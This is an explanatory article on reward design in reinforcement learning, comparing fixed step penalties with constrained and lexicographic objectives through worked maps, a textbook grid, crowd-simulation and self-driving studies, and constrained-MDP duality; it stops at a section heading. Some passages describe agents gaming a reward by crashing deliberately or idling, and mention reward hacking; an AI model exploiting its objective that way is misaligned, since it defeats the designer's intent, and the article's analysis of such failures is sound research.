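# Constrained and lexicographic objectives as alternatives to fixed time penalties

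## Why does a fixed time penalty make some agents idle and others reckless?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that a designer attaches to events, such as a positive amount for reaching a destination and a negative amount for a collision. Many tasks, such as delivery, also call for speed, so designers often subtract the same amount, called the step penalty or fixed time penalty, at every time step until the run ends. Adding this penalty to the rewards for success and failure gives a scalar objective, a single number that combines speed, success and failure with fixed weights.

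A fixed penalty per time step can go wrong in two ways. If it is too small, the agent may score highest by idling, staying safe without making progress towards the goal. If it is too large, the agent may score highest by acting recklessly, accepting more risk of failure than the designer wants in order to save time. In the extreme case, the agent fails on purpose because failure ends the episode and stops the penalties. Two alternatives avoid adding a time penalty to the reward. One minimises time subject to a limit on the probability of failure, and the other ranks completing the task strictly above finishing it fast. Whether they avoid the trade-off between idleness and recklessness, or only move it elsewhere, depends on exactly why adding a time penalty to the reward causes these problems.

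### The basic model

The usual mathematical model for such tasks is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available to the agent in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, in each situation.

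An episode is one run of a policy from the start state until it reaches the goal, a time limit, or a failure state, which is an undesired state such as a crash. A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. The run may continue after the agent enters a dead end. For example, a robot at the bottom of a stairwell may spin its wheels for hours. The goal probability of a policy is the probability that it reaches the goal without failing first.

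The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, and designers compare policies by their expected return, the average over everything that chance may do. With a step penalty of c, this average has three parts:

expected return = (goal probability × goal reward) − (failure probability × failure penalty) − c × (expected number of steps)

Most learning algorithms also discount future rewards. They multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. Discounting makes infinite sums finite and learning more stable, but it also changes how much an agent loses by waiting. The following example omits discounting.

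### One penalty on two maps

Suppose a robot has to cross Map A within 100 steps. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal, −200 for failing, and −c for every step. It can choose from four policies.

| Policy on Map A | Goal probability | Failure probability | Steps | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 100 | −100c |
| Long route | 0.99 | 0.01 | 20 | −1.01 − 20c |
| Short route | 0.90 | 0.10 | 5 | −19.1 − 5c |
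| Deliberate crash | 0 | 1 | 1 | −200 − c |

Each policy's expected return is a straight line in c, and it falls faster for policies that take more steps. The best policy therefore changes where two lines cross. Waiting and the long route have equal returns at c ≈ 0.0126 (80c = 1.01), the long and short routes at c = 1.206 (15c = 18.09), and the short route and the deliberate crash at c ≈ 45.2 (4c = 180.9). The robot idles for all 100 steps when c is below about 0.0126 and drives into the nearest wall when c is above about 45.2.

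Even a perfect optimiser would be idle at some penalties and reckless at others. With c = 0, it would stay where it is, because waiting scores zero and the long route scores −1.01, since a 1% chance of losing 200 outweighs a 99% chance of gaining 1.

Raising the goal reward from 1 to 3 eliminates the idle range on this map, but it also makes the robot accept more risk, because the ratio between the goal reward and the failure penalty determines how much risk is worth taking. With no step penalty and a goal reward of 1, setting off beats waiting whenever the chance of failure is below 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. With a reward of 3, the threshold rises to 3 in 203, or about 1.5%.

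Map B has the same two routes with the same dangers, but both routes and the time limit are ten times longer. A deliberate crash still takes one step.

| Best policy | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | c below 0.0126 | c below 0.00126 |
| Long route | 0.0126 to 1.206 | 0.00126 to 0.1206 |
| Short route | 1.206 to 45.2 | 0.1206 to 3.69 |
| Deliberate crash | above 45.2 | above 3.69 |

A penalty of c = 0.5 per step makes the agent take the prudent long route on Map A and the short route, with its 10% failure rate, on Map B. The weights imply an exchange rate between steps and failures, which the designer never wrote down and probably never thought about. Turning a success into a failure lowers the return by 201 units (the lost goal reward of 1 plus the penalty of 200), so at c = 0.5 each step saved offsets 0.5/201, or about a quarter of a percentage point, of extra failure. The short route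 raises the failure rate by 9 points on both maps. It saves 15 steps on Map A, which offsets only 3.7 points, but 150 steps on Map B, which offsets 37.

Any c between 0.0126 and 0.1206 selects the long route on both maps, so a designer who knew both in advance could choose 0.05. On a map a hundred times the size of Map A, however, the range for the long route would end at 0.01206, just below the 0.0126 where Map A's range begins, so no single penalty would select the long route on both.

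Practitioners encounter this as a tuning problem. In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained agents on rewards derived from language models' judgements. They describe a constant step penalty as a common safeguard against reward hacking (the exploitation of flaws in a reward function) and used one in nearly all their experiments. Yet they say that performance is highly sensitive to adjustments such as per-step penalties, which are often task-specific, and they suggest discounting as a less sensitive substitute. Discounting has its own difficulty, which the crowd simulations below illustrate.

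### The same regimes in a textbook grid

*Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, gives the best-known demonstration that behaviour changes in jumps as the time penalty grows. The figures here are from the third edition. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid with four columns, three rows and one blocked square. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square directly beneath it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Every non-exit square carries the same small "living reward", which is a step penalty when it is negative.

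At the book's default penalty of 0.04, the best policy is conservative and takes the long way round from the third square of the bottom row, instead of the shortcut past the −1 exit. With a penalty below 0.0221, it takes no risks. In the two squares where a slip could drop the agent into the −1 exit, it steers directly away from that exit, even though it then bumps into a wall many times before a slip moves it on. Between 0.0850 and 0.4278, the best policy takes the shortest route to the +1 exit, including the shortcut, despite the risk of falling into the −1 exit. From 1.6284 upwards, the agent heads for the nearest exit, even if that is the −1 exit. If the living reward is positive, the best policy avoids both exits for ever. These ranges do not cover the whole scale; Russell and Norvig mention six other optimal policies and leave them as an exercise.

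Other sources may give different numbers for this example. Hahsler's *MDP*, a worked implementation of the grid, follows a version that attaches rewards to moves instead of squares, so the final move earns its +1 or −1 without the 0.04 charge. This makes the start square worth 0.745, compared with 0.705 in the third edition. The shift is the same for every policy that eventually reaches an exit, so it does not by itself change which of them is best at a given penalty.

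A small time penalty produces idling on Map A but only extreme caution in the grid, where true idling requires a positive living reward. The grid has no deadline and no discounting, so the total reward of a policy that never finishes falls to minus infinity, however small the penalty. On Map A, the time limit caps the total penalty for waiting at 100c.

### How deadlines and discounting make waiting cheap

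Discounting caps the total penalty in the same way. A penalty of c per step, continued forever, has a discounted total of c/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 this is 100c, the same as the penalty for waiting on Map A. The time limit and the discount factor both help determine whether the step penalty can get an agent to move, though designers tend to treat them as technical settings of the training run.

A deadline can also push an agent towards risk. Russell and Norvig point out that if the agent in the grid stands at the foot of the shortcut with three steps left, it can reach the +1 exit only by going straight for it, past the danger. With 100 steps left and the same living reward, it has time to take the safe route.

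Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, ran into idling when they penalised simulated pedestrians for energy use to make them walk as people do. One part of the penalty grows with the square of walking speed, and the other accrues every second, even when the pedestrian stands still. The second part is effectively a fixed time penalty. Without discounting and with ample time, the pedestrian uses the least energy over a given distance by walking at a comfortable pace of about 1.3 metres per second. They calculated that under a typical discount factor of around 0.99, the optimal speed can drop to zero, because the seconds saved by arriving early lie far in the future and are heavily discounted, while the effort of walking is penalised immediately. A time limit has a similar effect, because standing still until the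 end uses less energy than walking unless the limit is more than twice the time the walk needs.

They add a third cause, which comes from the learning process rather than the objective. Early in training, an agent moves at random and rarely reaches the goal, so it incurs penalties for both time and movement. It has no experience of how to reduce the time penalty, but slowing down reduces the movement penalty immediately. The agent can therefore learn to stand still even where walking would score better.

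The experiments confirmed this. In five crowd scenarios, with eight training runs for each reward function, agents trained on the energy penalty without any extra reward for approaching the goal learned to stand still, even though the reward included a bonus for arrival. On a measure of energy that adds a penalty for not finishing, where lower is better, they scored between 450 and 464, while agents trained with the team's main method scored between 58 and 111. To separate the effect of discounting from that of clumsy early exploration, the researchers also taught agents to navigate with a different reward, then switched them to the pure energy penalty. These agents kept their performance without discounting, but with γ = 0.99 they deteriorated until they stood still for the whole episode.

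In one scenario from the same study, pedestrians had to wait for a moving car to clear their path. Agents rewarded for progress towards the goal and penalised only for excessive speed learned to rush recklessly across in front of the car, while agents trained with both the energy penalty and the progress reward waited for it to pass or walked behind it. The recklessness came from the reward for progress rather than a fixed penalty per step, so this result is related to the short route on Map B but does not test it directly.

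### The risk that hand-set weights imply

The weights imply an exchange rate between time and failure, which can be calculated and compared with what people accept. Knox, Allievi and colleagues did this for published research on self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They surveyed 19 publications and studied ten closely, largely by writing to the authors for missing details. The calculation was possible for nine of the ten.

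Nearly anyone would prefer a car that stays parked to one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher total reward.

The indifference-point test asks for more. Besides the parked car and the crash it uses a successful trip, and it looks for the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same value:

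return(parked) = p × return(success) + (1 − p) × return(crash)

A designer can read p as the lowest chance of success at which the car should set out. Knox and colleagues converted each p into kilometres driven per collision and compared the results with estimates for human drivers. As a deliberately low bar, they used a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17, whose crash rate they estimated roughly by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that. Even the strictest would give a higher score to driving than to staying parked for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

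These reward functions contain many terms besides time, and one of the functions came from work on a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should hold to the standards of real roads. The survey shows that capable researchers, setting weights by hand, arrived at risk tolerances that none of them would defend if they saw the figure written out. It does not show that step penalties in particular caused this.

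Applying the test to the running example shows that the robot is less cautious than its behavior on Map A suggests. It is indifferent between waiting and taking a 20-step route that succeeds with probability p when p = (200 − 80c)/201. This threshold is 0.995 at c = 0 and about 0.80 at c = 0.5, so in the second case the robot would accept a failure risk of up to about one in five rather than wait. It behaves prudently on Map A only because a safe route exists there. If rubble blocked both routes and left a 20-step path with a 15% chance of failure, the robot would take it under the same weights. On Map B with c = 0.5, there is no indifference point because the robot prefers even a certain crash after 200 steps, with a total penalty of 300, to waiting, with a penalty of 500.

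If a designer raises the collision penalty to curb recklessness, an agent that drives badly at first may correctly learn that it is not safe enough to drive, stay parked, and never gather the experience it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this danger but argue against lightening the penalty for good to avoid it. The penalty an agent can tolerate before it stops driving depends on how well it currently drives, and they argue that the definition of the task should not change with the learner's skill. They suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a light collision penalty and raising it in stages to its true value as the driving improves. This addresses the training problem, but the designer must still decide what the true value is.

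Designers seem to choose reward weights by watching the agent. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had picked a form for the reward and then adjusted its weights or terms until the agent behaved acceptably. Such tuning fits the weights to the setting in which the designer watches the agent, so someone who tuned c on Map A would have had no reason to doubt 0.5.

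### Where a step penalty is sound

A fixed step penalty works well when every policy worth considering is certain to reach the goal. The first two parts of the expected return are then the same for all of these policies, which differ only in their expected number of steps. The fastest policy is therefore best for any positive c, so c needs no tuning, and a reward of −1 per step gives the shortest-path problem.

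In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld give two conditions for this classical model, the stochastic shortest-path problem. Some policy must reach the goal with probability 1 from every state, which rules out dead ends. Any policy that might never reach the goal must have an infinite expected cost, which rules out waiting forever at a finite cost. Map A violates both conditions because its failure state allows no return and its time limit caps the cost of idling. A maze without traps satisfies them, as does a sliding-tile puzzle in which every move can be undone. Kolobov and colleagues caution that in larger problems it can be hard even to verify that no dead ends exist.

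In such settings a step penalty may also make learning much faster. Koenig and Simmons proved the classic result in 1993, and *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) restates it. The result concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state, in a deterministic task where the agent must find a goal. Suppose all estimates start at zero. If the only reward is +1 at the goal, the estimates stay at zero until the agent reaches the goal by accident, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states. If every step instead gives a reward of -1, the actions the agent has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, so it searches systematically. The number of steps then grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

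Sowerby and colleagues repeated the comparison on a chain of 60 states with the goal at the far end, and the agent again learned faster with the step penalty than with the goal reward. They attribute part of the advantage to a larger gap in value between the best action and the next best. At a discount factor of 0.95, this gap was about 0.05 with the step penalty and about 0.002 with the goal reward. A larger gap makes the best action easier to identify while the agent's value estimates are still rough.

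They also computed improved rewards for Russell and Norvig's grid, with a step penalty of 0.0223, a goal reward of 0.6119 and a penalty of 1 for the bad exit. Over 100,000 steps of learning, the agent preferred the right action 88,364 times, against 83,666 with the textbook's values. But this calculation starts from a policy the designer has already chosen and finds rewards that produce it. It makes a known behaviour quicker to learn but doesn't help the designer decide how much risk a saved minute is worth.

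A scalar objective can be right even when failure is possible, provided that the loss from failure can be given a value. Kolobov and colleagues imagine someone who remembers only on the day of a concert in another city that they have an expensive ticket. A private jet would almost certainly get them there in time, while a scheduled flight with a connection is far cheaper but may arrive too late. Missing the concert costs no more than the ticket, so everything at stake can be measured in money, and the scheduled flight is the sensible choice.

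When nobody can say how large the penalty for failure should be, combining it with the other costs hides what the designer may care about most, the probability of reaching the goal. Kolobov and colleagues give a three-state example with a penalty of 4 for ending in a dead end. One action has a cost of 1 and leads to the goal or the dead end with equal probability, so its expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The other has a cost of 3 and always reaches the goal. Because their expected costs are equal, an algorithm that minimises expected cost may return either action.

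## How do you ask for the fastest behaviour within a failure limit?

A designer who cannot put a price on failure can put a limit on it. In Kolobov and colleagues' three-state example, a limit of 10% on the chance of ending in the dead end rules out a policy that always takes the cheap action, and the designer no longer has to decide whether a dead end deserves a penalty of 4 or of 4,000. The problem becomes:

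minimise (expected number of steps) subject to (failure probability) ≤ δ

The designer chooses a limit δ, called a failure bound. For example, δ = 0.02 allows an average of at most two failures per hundred runs. Speed and safety are no longer added together in one objective, so the designer doesn't have to weigh them against each other in advance. Solving the problem still produces a penalty weight for failure, the multiplier, as a by-product.

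The general model is the constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP), in which the agent minimises the expected total of one cost while keeping the expected total of every other cost within a stated limit. Altman developed solution methods for undiscounted totals in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, and his 1999 book on constrained MDPs remains the usual reference.

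### Turning a probability into a total

The number of steps is already a total, since each step adds 1. To write the failure probability as a total, the designer adds a second cost, which is 1 when the agent enters a failure state and 0 otherwise. A failure state ends the run, so this cost adds up to 1 in a failed run and 0 in any other, and its average over many runs is the failure rate. *Quantitative Model-Checking of Controlled Discrete-Time Markov Processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2014) shows that the same conversion works for a very broad class of models, including those with continuous states.

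Some environments let the agent carry on after a failure. For example, a robot may scrape a wall and drive away. In *On reachability of Markov chains* (2018), Ávila and Junca handle this by adding one bit to the state, which records whether the agent has already entered the forbidden region. A failure counts only when the bit changes. Without the bit, every scrape would count, and the limit would apply to the expected number of scrapes per run. That number is at least as large as the probability of one or more scrapes, so the limit would still be safe, but it could exclude good policies. Khonji (2023), in *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs*, warns that this kind of approximation can give results arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

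### Failure bounds and completion bounds

An agent can miss the goal without failing, by running out of time or staying in a dead end, and a failure bound permits both. If δ is 0.005 on Map A, the best the robot can do is take the long route in half its runs and wait until time runs out in the other half.

A completion bound instead requires the goal probability to be at least a stated number. A completion bound of 0.98 implies a failure bound of 0.02, because a run that fails cannot also count as a success, but a failure bound of 0.02 does not imply a completion bound of 0.98. When there is a deadline, Khonji converts a completion bound into a failure bound by treating every state other than the goal as a failure if the agent is in it when time runs out. A goal probability of at least 0.98 is then equivalent to a failure probability of at most 0.02.

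Designers can also set separate limits on different kinds of failure in the same constrained MDP. For example, a delivery company might tolerate one crash in a thousand trips but five undelivered parcels in a hundred.

### Solving the problem by counting visits

The failure probability is an awkward function of the policy, because it involves products of action probabilities along every possible path. The standard remedy is to solve for different unknowns. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times per run that the agent takes action a in state s. These numbers together form the occupation measure, and both quantities in the problem are plain sums over it:

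expected steps = sum of x(s, a) over all states and actions

failure probability = sum of x(s, a) × (probability that a in s leads straight to failure)

Only some tables of numbers can come from a real policy. The agent must leave each ordinary state as often as it arrives there, so for every state s that does not end the run:

sum of x(s, a) over actions = (probability of starting in s) + (expected arrivals in s from other steps)

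The expected arrivals are again a sum, with each x(s′, a′) multiplied by the probability that a′ in s′ leads to s. No x(s, a) may be negative. The objective and constraints are all linear in the unknowns, so the problem is a linear program, which existing software can solve quickly and exactly. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* present the discounted version, where the expected arrivals are multiplied by γ.

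The solution gives a policy in which the agent in state s takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, a′) over all actions a′ in that state. If there is a deadline, as on Map A, the state must include the time remaining.

### The running example with a 2% limit

The robot on Map A makes one decision, at the start. Let w, l, s and k be the probabilities that it waits, takes the long route, takes the short route or crashes deliberately. With δ = 0.02, the program is:

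minimise 100w + 20l + 5s + k

subject to 0.01l + 0.10s + k ≤ 0.02 and w + l + s + k = 1

The solution is l = 8/9 and s = 1/9. The robot takes the short route in one run out of nine and the long route in the rest, which gives a failure probability of exactly 0.02 and an average of 18.33 steps.

Randomness helps because the long route uses only half of the permitted risk, and no single route can use the rest without exceeding the limit. A robot that had to pick one route would therefore take the long one every time and need 20 steps. With one constraint, an optimal policy never needs to mix more than two deterministic policies. For discounted problems in general, *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) describes optimal policies in which the number of constraints limits how much randomisation any run requires.

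Some designers will dislike a vehicle that chooses at random how dangerous a road to take, but ruling out randomness makes the optimisation much harder. Khonji notes that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even when the agent plans only two steps ahead, so no known algorithm solves every large instance efficiently.

Map B changes the routes' lengths but not their risks of failure, so the constraint and the best mixture stay the same, though the mixture now averages 183.33 steps. The failure bound holds the failure rate at 2% on both maps without any adjustment for their size, whereas the step penalty of 0.5 favoured the short route on Map B.

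### When the agent draws the lottery

The robot can choose its route at random either before setting off or at the fork. Choosing beforehand makes this a mixed policy, but the result is the same because the robot passes the fork only once. The timing matters when an agent can wait and try again.

*Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a start state, a goal state and a failure state. The aim is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal while keeping the probability of failure within a bound. At the start, the agent can stay put or make an attempt, and 90% of attempts leave it at the start. Suppose that one in ten of the remaining attempts ends in failure and the rest reach the goal, and that the failure bound is 9%.

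If the agent makes an attempt with the same positive probability at every step, however small, it will eventually succeed or fail, and it fails in 10% of runs. That exceeds the bound, so the only permitted policy of this type never makes an attempt and never reaches the goal. The agent does far better if it chooses at random, once at the start, whether to try at all. In 90% of runs it keeps trying until it succeeds or fails, and in the other 10% it never tries. It then fails in 9% of all runs and reaches the goal in 81%. Omidi and colleagues prove that the gap in goal probability between the two types of policy can come arbitrarily close to 100 percentage points.

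The example only works if the agent can wait forever without penalty. When the aim is to minimise expected steps without a deadline, a policy that waits forever in 10% of runs has an infinite expected duration. For policies with a finite expected duration, the visit counts are finite, and choosing at random in each state gives the same speed and failure probability as the lottery.

### Haviv's objection

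The 2% limit is an average over runs from the start state. In 900 runs on Map A, the robot takes the long route about 800 times and fails on about 8 of those runs. It takes the short route about 100 times and fails on about 10. The policy meets the limit, but anyone relying on a short-route run faces a 10% risk of failure.

A constrained optimum can also look wrong in the middle of a run. In an ordinary MDP, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it may reach later (Bellman's principle of optimality). *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) showed that this principle can fail under a constraint.

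*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) gives the numbers for his example. The agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time, on average, in "bad" states. With probability 0.5, it lands permanently in a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a junction with two options. Option a earns $10 per step, and option b earns $20 per step with 10% of the time in bad states. An agent that starts at the junction should choose b, since 10% is within the limit. An agent that starts at the beginning must choose a, because b would bring its overall average to 0.5 × (20% + 10%) = 15%, which exceeds the limit. The risk of landing in the zero-earning region therefore restricts the agent's choice at the junction, even though an agent at the junction can no longer enter that region.

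Misra and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* that in tasks with a goal and a failure state, the agent can end up in separate regions with no way from one to another. For example, suppose a delivery robot meets a storm on half its trips and then fails 3% of the time whatever it does. In clear weather, it can choose a slow road with a 0.5% failure risk or a fast road with a 1.5% risk. Under a 2% limit across all trips, the storms use up 1.5 percentage points, which leaves an average risk of 1% for clear days. The robot must therefore take the slow road on half of the clear days, even though the fast road's risk is below 2%.

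Chong and colleagues reply that the policy is still optimal at the junction, but for a problem with a different limit. The unlucky region accounts for 10 of the permitted 12.5 percentage points, and the remaining 2.5, spread over the half of runs that reach the junction, give a limit of 5% there. They doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, and they give a worse example, in which a person wants to limit the risk of going broke and has a tiny chance of winning the lottery. Because winning is so rare, what happens afterwards hardly affects the average, and if the chance is below 1 in 11, the optimal plan is to squander the winnings.

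Haviv preferred a limit that every run must meet with probability one. *Multichain Markov decision processes with a sample path constraint* (1991) had already studied this kind of limit for long-run average costs. Haviv noted that no policy can meet such a limit in his own example, because half of all runs enter the region where the agent spends 20% of its time in bad states. This kind of limit is even less useful for failure probabilities. A single run either fails or does not, so a limit on every run would forbid all risk, and the robot on Map A could only wait.

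Chong and colleagues suggest applying limits only to outcomes that the decision can still affect. A separate 2% limit for clear days would let the delivery robot always take the fast road, but its overall failure rate would then be 2.25%. For a company that cares about how many robots it loses per thousand trips, the original bound is right, and caution on clear days is a sensible way to make up for storms. Limits on individual situations are easier to defend if each trip carries a different passenger.

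Either way, an agent that replans during a run must not reset the limit to the original δ at each new state, because that would give it a new risk allowance every time. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) presents a planning algorithm that updates the limit after every move to account for the risk the plan had assigned to outcomes that did not occur.

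### Discounting hides late failures

Many constrained formulations discount the constrained cost as well as the objective. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 200 counts as 0.134 instead of 1. A policy that fails at step 200 in 14% of runs would therefore pass a 2% limit.

Discounting also makes the result depend on the size of the map again. Suppose failures on each route happen at its last step. With failures discounted at γ = 0.99, the best mixture under a nominal 2% limit takes the short route in 13.6% of runs on Map A and 31.5% on Map B. The true failure rates are 2.2% and 3.8%.

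If each run has a 1% chance of ending harmlessly at every step, the discounted total is the probability of failing before the run ends that way, so a discounted bound makes sense. Few robots work under such conditions. Brázdil and colleagues avoid the problem by discounting the payoff but not the risk, which they define as the probability of ever reaching a failure state.

### Bounds that no policy can meet

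On Map A, a completion bound of 0.995 has no solution, because even the long route succeeds only 99% of the time. Any failure bound there has a solution because waiting is perfectly safe, but a drone in flight can't wait safely. The designer can check a failure bound in advance by ignoring speed and computing the lowest failure probability that any policy achieves. Schmid, Miller and colleagues recommend this test in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026). If the lowest probability is above δ, the designer has to relax the bound or change the task.

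In this case, Brázdil and colleagues fall back on the policy with the lowest risk, breaking ties by highest payoff. This rule is lexicographic because it ranks safety strictly above payoff.

A task can also become infeasible along the way. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies constraints that the agent must satisfy at every step, using emergency braking as an example. The controller plans five steps ahead. It starts braking as hard as it can before the car has broken any constraint, but by then a violation is unavoidable. The paper attributes such cases to either a poorly trained policy or a badly designed constraint, such as one that covers too few future steps.

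### Chance constraints and tail-risk bounds

A failure bound limits an expected total, and critics often object that such limits overlook rare disasters. The objection applies when the amount of damage can vary. For example, one policy might cause 1 unit of damage in every run, while another causes 100 units in 1% of runs and none in the rest. Both average 1 unit per run, so a limit on expected damage can't distinguish them.

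| Type of bound | Example | 1 unit every time | 100 units in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | average of C at most 1 | 1: allowed | 1: allowed |
| Chance constraint | C above 10 in at most 0.5% of runs | 0%: allowed | 1%: excluded |
| Tail risk | average of C over the worst 5% of runs at most 10 | 1: allowed | 20: excluded |

The tail-risk measure in the table, conditional value at risk, depends on how bad the worst runs are, whereas the chance constraint treats 11 units of damage the same as 11,000.

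When C can only be 0 or 1, as with the first-entry cost, these differences disappear. The average of C is the probability of failure, so the expected-cost bound and the chance constraint are the same. The tail-risk bound also limits the probability of failure, but with a different threshold. If 2% of runs fail, the average over the worst 5% is 0.4, so a tail-risk limit of 0.4 is equivalent to δ = 0.02.

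Chance constraints are much harder to handle when costs vary in size. Lu and Yi (2026) explain in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that such a constraint depends on the whole distribution of C, so it is not linear in the visit counts. Whether another scrape would break the limit depends on how much damage the agent has already done. Their method therefore adds the remaining damage allowance to the state and calculates the probability of a violation step by step. They also find that, despite the harder computation, learning does not necessarily need more data if a suitable planning algorithm is available.

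Limits on risk also differ in the period they cover. *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* (El Chamie and Açıkmeşe, 2015) limits the probability that a search-and-rescue vehicle is in a dangerous region at each separate time step. Small risks add up under such a rule. An agent with an independent 2% chance of failing at each of 100 steps fails in 87% of runs. A joint chance constraint instead limits the probability of any failure during the whole run.

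Engineers have often replaced a joint constraint with a limit on each step, using Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. A limit of 0.02% on each of 100 steps therefore guarantees a total failure risk of at most 2%. Such limits are often stricter than necessary, since they would forbid a route whose only danger is a 1% risk at one doorway.

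This approximation is unnecessary when failure states end the run. Schmid and colleagues show that a joint constraint then depends only on whether the agent is in the failure state at the end, and they solve it as a constrained MDP with a fixed number of steps. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) describes the problem without a time limit as still open unless one accepts conservative approximations. Omidi and colleagues' lottery policies solve one version of it exactly, for a finite number of states, but they optimise the probability of reaching the goal rather than speed.

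## Is a constraint just a penalty with a better weight?

A bound on failures is largely equivalent, mathematically, to a penalty. The solution of a constrained problem comes with a multiplier, which is a penalty weight for failure, so the agent still trades steps against failures at a fixed rate, but a computer works out the rate instead of the designer. However, the right weight does not always lead the agent to the right policy, and a designer needs different knowledge to choose a weight than to choose a bound.

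### From a bound to a price

The usual way to turn a bound into a penalty is to form the Lagrangian, which adds the excess failure probability to the objective at a price of λ steps per unit:

L = expected steps + λ × (failure probability − δ)

For any fixed λ, minimising L is an ordinary single-objective problem. On Map A with δ = 0.02, the four policies compare as follows.

| Policy on Map A | L | Lowest when λ is |
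|---|---|---|
| Deliberate crash | 1 + 0.98λ | below 4.4 |
| Short route | 5 + 0.08λ | 4.4 to 166.7 |
| Long route | 20 − 0.01λ | 166.7 to 8,000 |
| Wait | 100 − 0.02λ | above 8,000 |

A policy that respects the bound has an excess of zero or less, so its L never exceeds its expected number of steps. The lowest L at any λ is therefore a lower limit on the expected steps of every policy within the bound. The highest of these limits is 18.33 steps, at λ = 166.7, where the long and short routes have the same L. This is exactly the average time of the best mixture under the 2% bound. The difference between the constrained optimum and the highest lower limit is called the duality gap. Here the gap is zero, which means the problem has strong duality.

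Finite constrained MDPs with a deadline or discounting have strong duality because they are linear programs. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved the same for discounted problems with continuous states and actions. The proof assumes bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which requires that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare.

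Their proof relies on mixing two policies. On Map A, the best time is 20 steps under a 1% bound and 5 steps under a 10% bound. Under a 5.5% bound, halfway between, the agent can average 12.5 steps by giving each action the average of its visit counts under the two policies. The curve of best time against bound therefore never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. At each point, a straight line touches the curve from below, and the steepness of that line is the multiplier.

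The multiplier is thus the number of steps traded for each failure. Moving from the long route to the short one saves 15 steps and adds 0.09 to the failure probability, or 166.7 steps per failure. A step penalty of c = 1.206, where the two routes tied in the scalar objective, gives the same rate, because turning a success into a failure lowers the return by 201 and 201/1.206 = 166.7. Paternain and colleagues conclude that varying the weight and varying the bound produce the same set of best trade-offs. They add that the relation between a given weight and its bound is not simple, and that specifying the bound is often considerably easier.

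The result weakens outside its assumptions. Paternain and colleagues show that if a neural network can only approximate the ideal policies, the loss is at most proportional to the approximation error. But they caution that many networks in use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. A robot that draws its steering angle from a single bell curve cannot divide its runs between a left turn and a right turn without sometimes driving straight at whatever lies between them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a gap appears when a transition probability is known only to lie within a range, and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

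### A tie at the right price

Strong duality guarantees that the right penalty weight gives the right expected time, but that weight does not determine the agent's policy. At λ = 166.7, the long route, the short route and every mixture of the two have the same L, so the penalised agent has no reason to take the short route in one run out of nine rather than in all of them or none. With a slightly lower weight, it always takes the short route and fails in 10% of runs, while a slightly higher weight makes it always take the long route.

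The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) calls the belief that the optimal multiplier solves the problem "the scalarization fallacy". An MDP with a single objective always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained MDP may have only randomised ones. At the optimal multiplier, both kinds of policy score equally well. The post compares this to playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time. Every strategy then does equally well, including always playing rock, but only the even mixture remains safe if the opponent can respond. A fixed penalty is like an opponent who never responds, so it gives the randomised policy no advantage over the deterministic one.

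How much this matters depends on the task. On Map A, always taking the long route requires 20 steps instead of an average of 18.33, and many designers would accept the extra steps to avoid choosing routes at random. If the bound is exactly 1%, any penalty weight between 166.7 and 8,000 selects the long route, as the bound does.

Paternain and colleagues' own experiment is another mild case. Their agent crosses a grid by one of two bridges. The unsafe bridge gives the shorter path, but the agent has to stay off it with 99% probability. The agent learned to take the safe bridge. An exactly optimal policy would still use the unsafe bridge in the 1% of runs the bound permits, but this would hardly change the average time.

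### A route that no penalty selects

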